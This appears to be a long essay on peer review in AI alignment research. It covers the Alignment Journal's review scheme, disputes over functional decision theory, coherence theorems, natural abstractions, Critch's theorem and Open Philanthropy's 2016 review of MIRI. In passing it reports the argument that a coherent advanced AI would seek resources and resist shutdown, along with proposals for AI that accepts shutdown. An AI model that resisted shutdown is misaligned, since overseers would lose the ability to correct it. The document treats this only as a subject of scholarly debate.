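In a survey cited by the Alignment Journal, 75% of editors chose finding willing reviewers as the hardest part of their job. The journal intends to pay most reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600.

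The organisers acknowledge that editors might favour their friends, and that other academics might see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Most reviewers who work for governments, including staff at the UK AI Security Institute, couldn't accept a fee but could have it donated to a charity. The organisers say they will change or scrap the scheme if it has bad effects.

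Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default. The organisers acknowledge that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone outside learning who did it.

#### Abstracts written by reviewers

Each published paper will carry a second abstract, written by a reviewer to help people decide whether to read the paper. The reviewer will describe the paper's strengths and weaknesses and relate it to earlier work. The authors can ask for changes, and can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewer can't agree on the wording. The reviewer would get another $300 under the same schedule.

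Abram Demski's paper at ODYSSEY, the 2025 meeting of the ILIAD conference series, had a reviewer abstract by Daniel Alexander Herrmann. The paper was about updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Demski gave conditions under which such an agent would have no reason to replace its own way of making decisions. Herrmann credited him with formalising the idea of a "fair" decision problem, one that can penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He also warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions, that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic, and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals.

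An outsider could learn much more from this than from a vote count. Another reviewer wrote that a paper on random neural networks, offered as a contribution to ARC's research, was a fairly straightforward extension of known results but still useful. The organisers chose these examples to show the format at its best. They ask reviewers to describe particular faults without giving an overall verdict. Readers will also see abstracts only for accepted papers, so they won't learn why the editors rejected the others.

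#### Using AI in review

Authors and reviewers may use language models freely, but remain responsible for what they submit. The Alignment Journal is developing one tool to find mistakes for an editor to check before sending a paper out for review, and another to suggest reviewers. It may also buy specialised AI reviews at about $30 each. Reviewers would see these only after writing their own reports, so that the AI's opinion doesn't anchor theirs.

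The best field evidence on AI reviewing comes from AAAI, a large AI conference, which gave each of the 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting an AI-written review. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the widest gaps in finding technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, and some misread the paper. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The survey measured opinions of the reviews, not how many of the errors they reported were real, and newer models may do better.

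The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, found that overall ratings from the strongest AI models it tested agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other. The comparison used only 33 to 45 paired evaluations, and the result could partly reflect how much human reviewers disagree.

### Whether reviewers from the field would be outsiders

Every specialist journal draws reviewers from its own field, since a review by someone who doesn't know the subject is of little use. Reviewers for the Alignment Journal have to decide whether a paper is valuable to alignment researchers, and many will have entered the field because they already believed in a particular approach. That belief could affect their reviews more than a topologist's opinion of topology's practical value would affect a review of a theorem.

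Nguyen's argument about selection implies that agreement among such reviewers is good evidence that a proof is correct, but weak evidence that the programme behind it is valuable. A reviewer from another alignment organisation can be independent of the author's employer and still share the community's assumptions. The test of value makes this problem harder to correct. A theory could fascinate forty specialists, and so count as the most valuable thing for them to read, without helping to make any AI system safe.

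To guard against insularity, the organisers want to recruit heavily from neighbouring disciplines and usually to invite at most one reviewer whom the author suggests. Anyone can volunteer to review a paper, and the AI search tool is supposed to find experts who have no connection to the field through colleagues or citations. Volunteers will probably be people who already follow alignment research, though, so editors who wanted a sceptic would have to use the other methods.

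The journal's funders are also close to the field. Its first-year funder is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also gave money to MIRI in 2020. The senior editors have authority over all scholarly decisions, and the funding gives donors no say over individual papers. But the journal depends on donors who already take the subject seriously.

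Reviewers from established disciplines may recognise an old idea under a new name, as a moral philosopher would with coherent extrapolated volition, but dismiss a result because they don't see what problem it solves. A panel that also includes alignment researchers seems better than either group alone. It would reduce insularity only if the editors took outsiders' objections to a paper's premise as seriously as insiders' objections to its proofs. No papers had come out under this system by early September, so there was no record of what editors do when the two groups disagree.

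### Proofs checked by machine

A theorist can establish that a proof is correct without a sympathetic reviewer by using Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write out a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. If the checker accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. A stranger can run the same check, whatever they think of the author or the author's community.

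Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims in English. In alignment theory this can be most of the difficulty, because people dispute what words such as "agent" and "goal" mean. A computer could confirm that a theorem holds for every object that fits a definition of "agent", but not that a future AI system would fit it.

The invented papers about the dishonest adviser have the same gap. Lean could verify the third paper's bound on the overseer's losses, but the bound assumes that the adviser never plans ahead. Lean would accept this assumption as a condition of the theorem, so the proof would be correct but wouldn't apply to an adviser that did plan ahead.

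If AI systems become able to produce and check theorems in large numbers, alignment theorists could have far more correct results than anyone has time to assess, and a proof checker would not help them choose which to read first. Automated checking would help nonprofits answer doubts about their proofs, but not about the relevance of their work. University departments would face a similar problem, since a referee could no longer treat a long and difficult proof as a sign that the result was worth having. Reviewers who didn't have to check each line could spend their time on the assumptions, and ask which of them a dangerous system would violate.

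## Examples cited for insularity in nonprofits

Critics of the nonprofits and their forums can point to three disputed pieces of work: a theory of rational choice from MIRI, a claim that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions. In each case, competent people from outside the project eventually examined the work in public. Andrew Critch also began work on a theorem at MIRI and published it in a logic journal, which is evidence against insularity.

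### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) begins with a puzzle about twins. You and someone who reasons exactly as you do sit in separate rooms, and each of you must cooperate or defect. You each get $1 million if you both cooperate and $1,000 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

Causal decision theory, the most popular academic account, compares what each act would cause. Your choice cannot affect your twin's, and you gain $1,000 by defecting whatever she does, so you should defect. She reasons the same way, and you each leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, favours the act that would be the best news. Cooperating would be good news about your twin, so you should cooperate. But suppose smoking is harmless, and a hidden lesion causes both cancer and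 a love of smoking. Smoking would be bad news about the lesion, so on the evidential theory you should give up a harmless pleasure.

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule that would get both cases right. In functional decision theory, you treat your decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results everywhere that function is computed. Your twin computes the same function, so if it yields "cooperate" for you, it does for her too. A lesion doesn't compute your decision, so choosing to smoke doesn't affect whether you have one, and you can smoke.

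The rule has a stranger consequence when a blackmailer threatens only people she predicts will pay. People who would refuse rarely receive a threat, so under the theory you should refuse even after you have been threatened. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1 million, so refusing is the better policy as long as the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in 1,000.

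### What the referee said

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended inviting another version with major changes, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of revisions. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his referee reports, but he published part of this one in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) to explain why the theory was struggling in academic philosophy.

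Schwarz disagreed with the theory. If you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and would never face such a choice again, he thought you would be "insane" not to pay. He admitted that this was not much of an objection, since neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also doubted that people who followed the theory would do better. Suppose that having children would make you miserable, but your father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If following the theory meant not having children, you would probably not exist. You would rather exist, so under the theory you should have children and be miserable. He preferred to explain cooperation by what people care about. If you mind your twin's losses as much as your own, you should also cooperate under causal decision theory.

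These disagreements were not his reason for withholding approval, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads. He wrote that a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments, and he thought this one did only the first. It closely resembled earlier proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, but the version he read mentioned neither. The version now online names Gauthier, but not Fisher, in a list of six people with similar ideas. He also found the paper's criticisms of rival theories "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken".

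His most serious technical complaint was about impossible suppositions. Anyone who applies the theory has to ask what would happen if a function gave a different output from the one it actually gives, which is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. In ordinary mathematics, every statement, even a contradiction, follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares flagged this as an open problem but did not say how to calculate the probabilities.

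Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He denied that the editors had rejected it because its authors were outsiders. This is one referee's account, but it describes both sides as open to discussion. The authors had submitted their work to strangers and revised it at least once, and Schwarz was willing to see it published even though he thought the theory was wrong. The faults he found, especially the missing literature, are what one would expect from people who had mostly discussed the subject with each other.

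### The bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill noticed that many rationalists took functional decision theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had said little about it publicly. His *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives what became the best-known counterexample to the theory.

You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor simulated you to find out which box you would choose. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing in it. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left you a note saying that she predicted Right. Nobody else remains in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

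According to functional decision theory, you should take Left. If your decision procedure yielded "Left", it would have done so in the simulation too, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb. MacAskill thought this absurd. He proposed a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which holds that a person who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best one.

Abram Demski, then at MIRI, had seen a draft and replied at length in the comments. He compared MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. Demski judged a policy by its expected value before the prediction, when nobody knew whether there would be a bomb.

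| Policy on finding the note | Value before the prediction | Value after reading the note |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No cost, with a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death | Certain death |
| Take Right | A loss of $100, almost certainly | A loss of $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy by the first standard, unless avoiding death is worth more than about $10²⁶, but it is suicide by the second. The two men agreed about the numbers but disagreed about which standard determines what is rational.

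MacAskill thought his opponents were answering the question of which decision procedure it is best to have, rather than which act is right. He accepted both that it is good to be someone who refuses blackmail and that someone who is already being blackmailed should pay. He thought the best procedure to program into an AI would depend on messy facts about its environment and computing power, and would not resemble any of the standard theories.

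Demski conceded more on the foundations. MacAskill had complained that functional decision theory was a "promissory note" without an account of impossible suppositions. Demski agreed that this was a "grave difficulty" that would seem damning if any other approach could avoid it. He thought none could, because a causal theorist who believes that physics is ultimately mathematical would face the same problem. He regarded logical induction as a substantial answer to the worry about probabilities, but not as a full account of impossible suppositions. He also said that functional decision theory was partly vague by design, because it was an umbrella term for several theories developed around MIRI. That may be convenient for people who already know the particular theories, but it makes functional decision theory hard for outside critics to refute.

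Another commenter on MacAskill's post found a version of the bomb argument that worked, at least for human beings. If the simulation also sees a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person would reason that the choice matters only if she is real, and take Right. Updateless decision theory, which is closely related to functional decision theory, can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter didn't think this mattered much for AI, since nobody needs to build a system with such values.

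MacAskill showed his draft to a defender of functional decision theory, who conceded the points he thought were right, and a third person improved MacAskill's example. In an echo chamber, people would have dismissed MacAskill because of who he was. But the discussion settled little. In June 2026 a blogger claimed in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* to have spent half of his time in the Bay Area arguing about decision theory, and repeated that the theory was both underspecified and implausible. The post had −13 points on LessWrong and 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its confrontational title may have put readers off, so the votes are weak evidence of whether LessWrong's readers distrust outsiders.

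### A related paper in a philosophy journal

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), co-written by an academic philosopher, did defend the theory in a leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*. MIRI had posted a workshop version in 2017. It announced the acceptance in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019), noting that a vote had once ranked the journal second in philosophy for quality.

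The paper argues against causal decision theory with examples such as this one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo, he is never wrong, and you will die if you are in the same city as him. You value your life at $1,000. For $1 you can buy a truly random coin, which even Death cannot predict, and flip it to choose the city. Using the coin raises your chance of survival from zero to 50%.

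According to Levinstein and Soares, a causal decision theorist should decline the coin. Because Death's location is already fixed, she evaluates each city as if her choice had no bearing on where he is. No matter how she divides her belief between the cities, at least one will seem to offer a survival chance of 50% or better, worth $500 or more. The coin seems to be worth only $499, which is $500 minus its $1 price, so she doesn't buy it and dies. On functional decision theory, Death's prediction varies with her decision procedure, so the coin is well worth its price.

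The manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges the gap that Schwarz and MacAskill complained of. It says that functional decision theory needs a full theory of such impossible suppositions to succeed, and that none exists yet. It also says explicitly that an agent should imagine a change in her algorithm rather than in her act, which is close to the wording Schwarz had recommended. The manuscript was anonymised for review, so MIRI's name could not have helped or hurt it much.

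The referees' approval shows that ideas from MIRI could meet an academic standard without changing the subject, though the referees did not have to believe the theory, and their approval does not resolve the bomb example. Other academics then took up the unsolved part. Alexander Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* argues that the problem of impossible suppositions rarely arises for people, because hardly anyone knows which function describes their own decisions. The problem may arise for an AI system with access to its source code, and Kocurek thinks it can be solved there, though he leaves open how best to do so. He is a causal decision theorist and thinks functional decision theory's verdicts are wrong.

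So functional decision theory is not an example of a closed conversation. Nor is it, for the most part, an example of a private vocabulary, since its defenders used the standard terms and puzzles of academic decision theory. But Levinstein and Soares write in their manuscript that the theory developed through "largely unpublished" dialogue among collaborators, and review came late. An earlier exchange with specialists might have supplied the missing literature and made it clear much sooner that the two sides were partly answering different questions.

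### Whether rational agents must maximise expected utility

The second example is more damaging. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each outcome a number and always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Alignment researchers often argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would behave this way, because "coherence theorems" showed that any other agent could lose something it valued for no gain. From this they inferred that such an AI would seek resources and resist shutdown.

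In a 2023 forum post under the name EJT, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on the shutdown problem, denied that any such theorem existed. He went through the results people had cited and reported the content of each.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility | They do not mention losses for an agent that breaks the axioms |
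| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into a sure loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns beliefs and does not mention losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being strictly worse than another only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | It assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive |

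Thornley focused on completeness, the axiom that rules out incomplete preferences, such as those of someone torn between law and music. His own example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg might not decide it.

Philosophers have an argument that such gaps are dangerous. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. You swap them for the album, since you don't prefer either. Then you swap the album for the egg alone, for the same reason. You are now a dollar poorer, even though you could see both offers coming. Thornley replied that your preferences don't force you to make the second swap. You can adopt a policy of never taking an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. You would then refuse the egg alone, because you had already given up the egg and the dollar. He showed that if an agent has transitive preferences and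 knows what offers are coming, this policy never requires it to act against a preference and always protects it from this kind of loss.

The distinction between a theorem and an argument matters because a theorem needs no further defence once proved. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 arguing for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness, so respected academics also believe that rational preferences are complete. But his arguments rest on assumptions that a reader can reject, and those for the other axioms assume completeness.

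#### The best reply

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) gave the most interesting reply in *Why Not Subagents?*. They conceded that no existing theorem shows that agents must have complete preferences, but argued that agents with incomplete preferences would want to complete them. They treated such an agent as a committee that makes a trade only if every member accepts it. Suppose a committee has two members, and half of the offers would give the first member 3 and take 1 from the second, while the other half would do the reverse. The committee would refuse every offer and gain nothing. If the members agreed in advance to accept every offer, each would gain 1 per offer on average. They therefore have a reason to agree, and once they do, the committee trades off their interests at a fixed rate, as an agent with complete preferences would.

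The reply is a good reason to doubt that gaps in preferences will last in a capable system that can bind itself. However, it treats the agent as a committee whose members have their own utilities, and an AI trained to keep its gaps might not fit that description. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) later gave a real theorem for a restricted setting, where each action fixes the next state exactly and the agent's values concern only the final state. Because it too assumes complete preferences, it does not establish the old claim about agents in general.

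#### How long the claim went unchallenged

Thornley traced the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, published about sixteen years before Thornley's post. Omohundro said he had derived the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms, but he overlooked completeness. People had disputed the wider argument in the meantime. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) answered Rohin Shah, who had denied that coherence makes an AI pursue goals in a worrying way. In a 2019 post, *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth came closer to identifying the error when he argued that a market can avoid exploitation without complete preferences. Despite such criticism, people went on citing theorems for the claim.

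This looks like a failure of review, made worse by the collective name "coherence theorems", which let authors cite the theorems without saying which one they meant. Thornley found that authors were often unclear about this, although the individual theorems are famous and, he says, one only has to look up what they state. A referee from decision theory would probably have asked which theorem was meant. But the claim appeared in papers as well as forum posts, so formal publication did not reliably prevent the error.

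The correction came from Thornley, who was partly an outsider. He had trained as a philosopher and, according to his forum profile (EJT), had worked mostly on the moral importance of future generations before turning to AI. He wrote the post during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and it appeared on the community's forum. The nonprofits had let a mistake in a fairly important argument stand for years, and one of them then funded the person who exposed it. His proposal for AI systems that accept shutdown depends on incomplete preferences, which few people would have considered while they believed that a theorem ruled them out.

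### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's own programme starts from the guess that many different minds will form roughly the same concepts, because the world favours some summaries over others. If that is right, researchers might find recognisable concepts such as "tree" or "person" inside an AI system and use them to specify what they want. Wentworth developed the idea largely in forum posts, so outsiders had to piece together what he had proved from many places.

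Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner did that work in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review that they also published on the forums. They stated the programme's main claims and formally proved several of its results. One of these, the telephone theorem, concerns a long chain of people passing on a message. No copy can contain more information about the original than the copy before it, so the amount of information falls towards some limit. Far along the chain, people pass on what remains almost without loss. Wentworth proposes that useful concepts consist of information that survives over long distances in this way. The temperature of a gas is an example, since you can estimate it from almost any part of the gas.

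The reviewers found that the theorems did not establish the main hypothesis. The theorems describe a kind of information that exists in the world, but do not show that different minds will converge on it. Important results held only in an infinite limit, while real systems are finite and their concepts only approximate. The reviewers also criticised the programme for its imprecision and shortage of experiments, and questioned how much it would help with alignment even if it succeeded.

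Wentworth and Lorell have since addressed part of this in a preprint, *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents who make the same predictions about what they observe but explain them with different hidden variables, and they give conditions under which one agent's variables are guaranteed to translate into the other's. Roughly, a variable has to account for all the connections between different parts of the data and be recoverable from any one part. The result holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met, which addresses the complaint about infinite limits. The preprint doesn't show that neural networks learn such variables, so the main hypothesis remains a conjecture.

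This work had no formal review, but volunteers did much of what formal reviewers would have done. Jenner and Lang were doctoral students at Berkeley and Amsterdam, and all three reviewers already worked on alignment. They were independent enough to say that the central claim was unproved, but less able to notice if a statistician had solved part of the problem under another name. An outsider also could not have counted on getting such a review, because nobody had to write one and few people would volunteer for so much work.

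### Critch's theorem

Andrew Critch posted the first version of his bounded Löb's theorem in 2016, while he was at MIRI. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, a leading journal in its field, published it in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. The paper concerns a version of the twins' puzzle in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code.

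Suppose that two programs each search for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperate if they find one, and otherwise defect. Both will cooperate, though one might expect them to defect because each is waiting to establish what the other will do. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable.

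That argument assumes that the programs can search forever. A real program has to stop at proofs of some length, k characters, and the proof it needs might be longer. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches. The proof has to mention k, but a large number k can be written in far fewer than k characters, so the proof fits within the limit when k is large enough. The two programs do not have to be copies of each other. If their proof system is sound, no other program can exploit them, because they cooperate only after proving that the other side will.

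Functional decision theory has no agreed account of what it means to suppose that your own algorithm gave a different answer. Critch avoided this problem by specifying the programs exactly. He kept the question about cooperation that had interested MIRI, and it is still in the journal version's full title. So work that began in a nonprofit could pass demanding external review without drifting from its original question, although it took more than three years to go from preprint to publication.

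It probably helped that the problem could be stated as a theorem in an existing branch of logic, whereas natural abstractions did not clearly belong to any existing field. The journal's approval also does not settle whether the result is relevant, because current AI systems do not decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about each other's code.

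## What outside reviewers found at MIRI in 2016 and 2017

In 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had to decide how much money to give MIRI. It found the research hard to judge because the work didn't fit any one academic subfield and few people outside MIRI knew it well. So it asked computer scientists to review some of MIRI's results. It later published its conclusions and many of the reviews.

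### How the review worked

MIRI supplied five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a system could reason reliably about computations like its own. The funder had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute. The funder also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano might have helped write, because he was now one of its technical advisers.

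The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all machine learning researchers. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. Three of the papers had two external reviews each, and a paper about a theorem prover had one, because suitable readers were hard to find. (That makes seven reviews from eight people, and the funder's account doesn't explain the difference.)

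The fifth result, logical induction, had no external review, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who was in charge of the funder's work on AI risk, reviewed it after a presentation.

The external reviewers and the advisers answered different questions, set out in an email that Soares (2016) reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The reviewers considered whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of topics such as reasoning with limited computing power. The advisers considered how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and then whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI. This kept technical quality mostly separate from relevance. Dewey also spent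 about 100 hours studying the agenda and talking to MIRI's staff, and the funder's staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

### The verdict and the money

Both groups thought most of the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The theorem-prover paper was a clear exception, and one unfinished draft got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

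The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems of agent foundations would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed most strongly that this research would be especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some still believed that versions of it could be valuable, and the funder called its own view of the research's relevance particularly tentative.

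Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. To help MIRI grow as fast as possible, it would have given about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It wrote that it could have made a case for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year. Part of the money was a reward for MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem, and part was compensation for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. The amount is therefore weak evidence of how good anyone thought the theory was.

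The comparison with a graduate student annoyed some readers, including Cotton-Barratt (2016), who called it "bemusingly unfair" in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*. He thought MIRI's output might match that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, and that the wording implied a much lower standard. He also credited MIRI with stating vague problems precisely, after which the solutions are sometimes easy.

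Steinhardt replied in the comments that the reviewers had considered this kind of contribution too. He quoted one reviewer who could not see why the properties in a MIRI paper were the right ones to study, and who complained that the researchers didn't seem to be thinking about that question. Cotton-Barratt accepted that he had misjudged the reviews, but was still unsure whether MIRI was building useful theory and explaining it badly, or wasn't building anything useful. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly because its staff had repeatedly failed to convince him that decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later.

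Reviewers can't assess ideas that exist only in conversation, and another commenter thought an awful lot of MIRI's knowledge was folklore of this sort. The commenter had promised to write up an idea from a MIRI workshop and could explain it at a party, but got completely lost when trying to put it on paper.

Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, favoured working harder to explain existing research, but she thought that choosing problems that will be easy to explain could discourage ambitious work. Choosing problems that way is close to disciplinary drift. Cotton-Barratt agreed with her distinction but suspected that MIRI put too little effort into explanation.

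### What MIRI expected reviewers to say

Before the reviews began, Nate Soares estimated how likely external reviewers were to call each paper bad, "meh" or good.

| Paper | Subject | Bad / meh / good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities that respect logical relations between claims | 20% / 60% / 20% | One reviewer liked the general area but not the particular problems, and another was "not extremely impressed" |
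| *Asymptotic Convergence* | Learning to predict when feedback can be extremely late | 35% / 57% / 8% | One reviewer found gaps in the proofs, and another thought the conclusions added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | A Bayesian account of approximation algorithms | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | How a logical system can trust proofs made in a copy of itself | 25% / 65% / 10% | The reviewer found it technically impressive |

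The forecasts were fairly good overall, except that Soares gave the most successful paper only a 10% chance of a good review. If each forecast applies to a single review, and the seven reviews were independent, the forecasts imply about a 73% chance of at least one good review. Soares expected it to come from a different paper.

Soares also published a comment Eliezer Yudkowsky had made in advance, arguing that difficulty was the wrong thing to look for. Yudkowsky expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, so that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought when MIRI's solution to a problem looked hard, that was because its researchers were still confused. His example of progress was an early proposal by Stuart Armstrong for making an AI indifferent to its off switch. The proposal failed completely but helped people see that the problem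 was open.

If Yudkowsky was right, a funder could infer almost nothing about relevance from a low score for difficulty. The funder would also have little else to judge by, because outsiders can judge the difficulty of a proof far more easily than the value of a simple idea. MIRI had predicted that, without long discussions, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. But it didn't treat their poor opinion as a sign of success, the way members of the echo chambers Nguyen describes treat outside criticism.

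### Gaps in a proof and an existing framework

Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. An external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* then reported several and wrote that "the validity of the results cannot be established". The reviewer suspected, however, that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort.

One of the flaws involved a standard kind of bound, used to show that a total is unlikely to reach some limit. The bound is valid if the limit is fixed in advance, but the paper applied it to a limit that itself depended on chance. In the extreme case where the limit is the total itself, the total is certain to reach it, even if the bound puts the probability at most at 1%. The paper also asserted without proof that the quantities in its argument formed a Markov chain, in which each step depends on the past only through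 the step before it.

Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of its authors, wrote clarifications that dealt with the Markov chain and a related point, and MIRI updated the paper. Soares did not discuss the random limit in his reply, though the reviewer had suggested a possible fix. External review worked here as its advocates say it does, since a stranger found gaps that Taylor and her coauthors had missed.

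The same reviewer complained that the paper rebuilt an existing framework. Computer scientists had studied learning with delayed feedback for years, and the reviewer thought their framework would have been completely sufficient. One of the funder's advisers also wondered how much of the proof's complexity came from the authors not knowing the literature.

Soares had predicted this objection before the reviews. He defended the new framework by saying that MIRI cared about the problem for unusual reasons, and that most of the usual simplifications would disconnect it from the question MIRI wanted to answer. The aim was a system that sees the results of many computations as they finish and learns to predict later ones. In his reply, Soares conceded that the notation was stranger than it needed to be, because "we aren't natives to this subfield".

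In one criticism, the reviewer asked why the paper did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper contained an environment designed to defeat that method. When a fair coin in that environment comes up heads, a forecaster who always predicts 1 can look excellent because of that single toss, and by the end of the run the method assigns almost all probability to the next result being a 1.

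This is roughly what resisting disciplinary drift looks like. A referee suggests the discipline's usual version of a problem, and the author refuses because that version leaves out what matters. But an author who doesn't know the literature might give the same reason, and both explanations seem partly true here. The counterexample supports Soares's claim that the standard method was inadequate, but one conversation with a specialist might have prevented the fault in the notation.

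Soares added that MIRI looked for problems that did not fit well in academia, because it could make more difference by working on them. An adviser had suggested, as an example of good research, double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate the value of the situations it might reach. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but thought machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI's help.

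### The theorem-prover paper

The best-received paper, *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), is about software that can replace itself. Its example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file and can install a new version of itself only if someone supplies a proof that the new version is safe. To trust this arrangement, we need to know that whatever the system can prove is true.

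A consistent system of logic with enough arithmetic cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. Suppose it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". Since it can also prove that 0 does not equal 1, it could then prove that 0 = 1 is not provable, and therefore that it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no such system can prove its own consistency.

Fallenstein and Kumar therefore added the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists when they worked with a copy of higher-order logic inside itself, using the proof checker HOL4. Such a cardinal is an infinity large enough to provide the sets needed to interpret everything in the copy. Under this assumption, anything provable in the copy is true in the original.

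The copy cannot use this assumption, so the method justifies only one replacement. It can cover more if we assume several such cardinals, each larger than the last. We call a version safe for t updates if it and its successors behave safely through t replacements. To prove that the present version is safe for t + 1 updates, we assume t + 1 cardinals. Its successor has to be safe for only t updates, and the proof about the successor can assume t cardinals. The same argument works for every later version, because each replacement leaves one fewer cardinal to assume and one fewer update to cover.

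The external reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done this work, but pointed out that the authors had not tried it on a real self-updating program. The reviewer didn't think they had built the working proof checker such a program would need. Soares agreed and reported that a follow-on project led by Kumar was going slowly.

The advisers doubted the paper's relevance. One expected AI systems to reason mainly by rules of thumb, so logical obstacles of this kind would probably not matter. Soares also thought that practical AI would not be built from theorem provers, but he argued that a rule of thumb will probably fail if it approximates a method that fails when it reasons about itself. He hoped the paper would encourage researchers who verify software to build tools for systems that change themselves.

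Soares recalled that Fallenstein and Kumar's paper "strips out the AI motivation entirely". That is nearly right, since they never discuss AI, but they do explain why self-replacing systems need their method. In a blog announcement, *New paper* (2015), MIRI linked the work to its research on self-improving agents and gave as a motive that few people had tried to model verification systems inside themselves. Fallenstein and Kumar left out AI but still addressed the same problem, so the omission was not drift.

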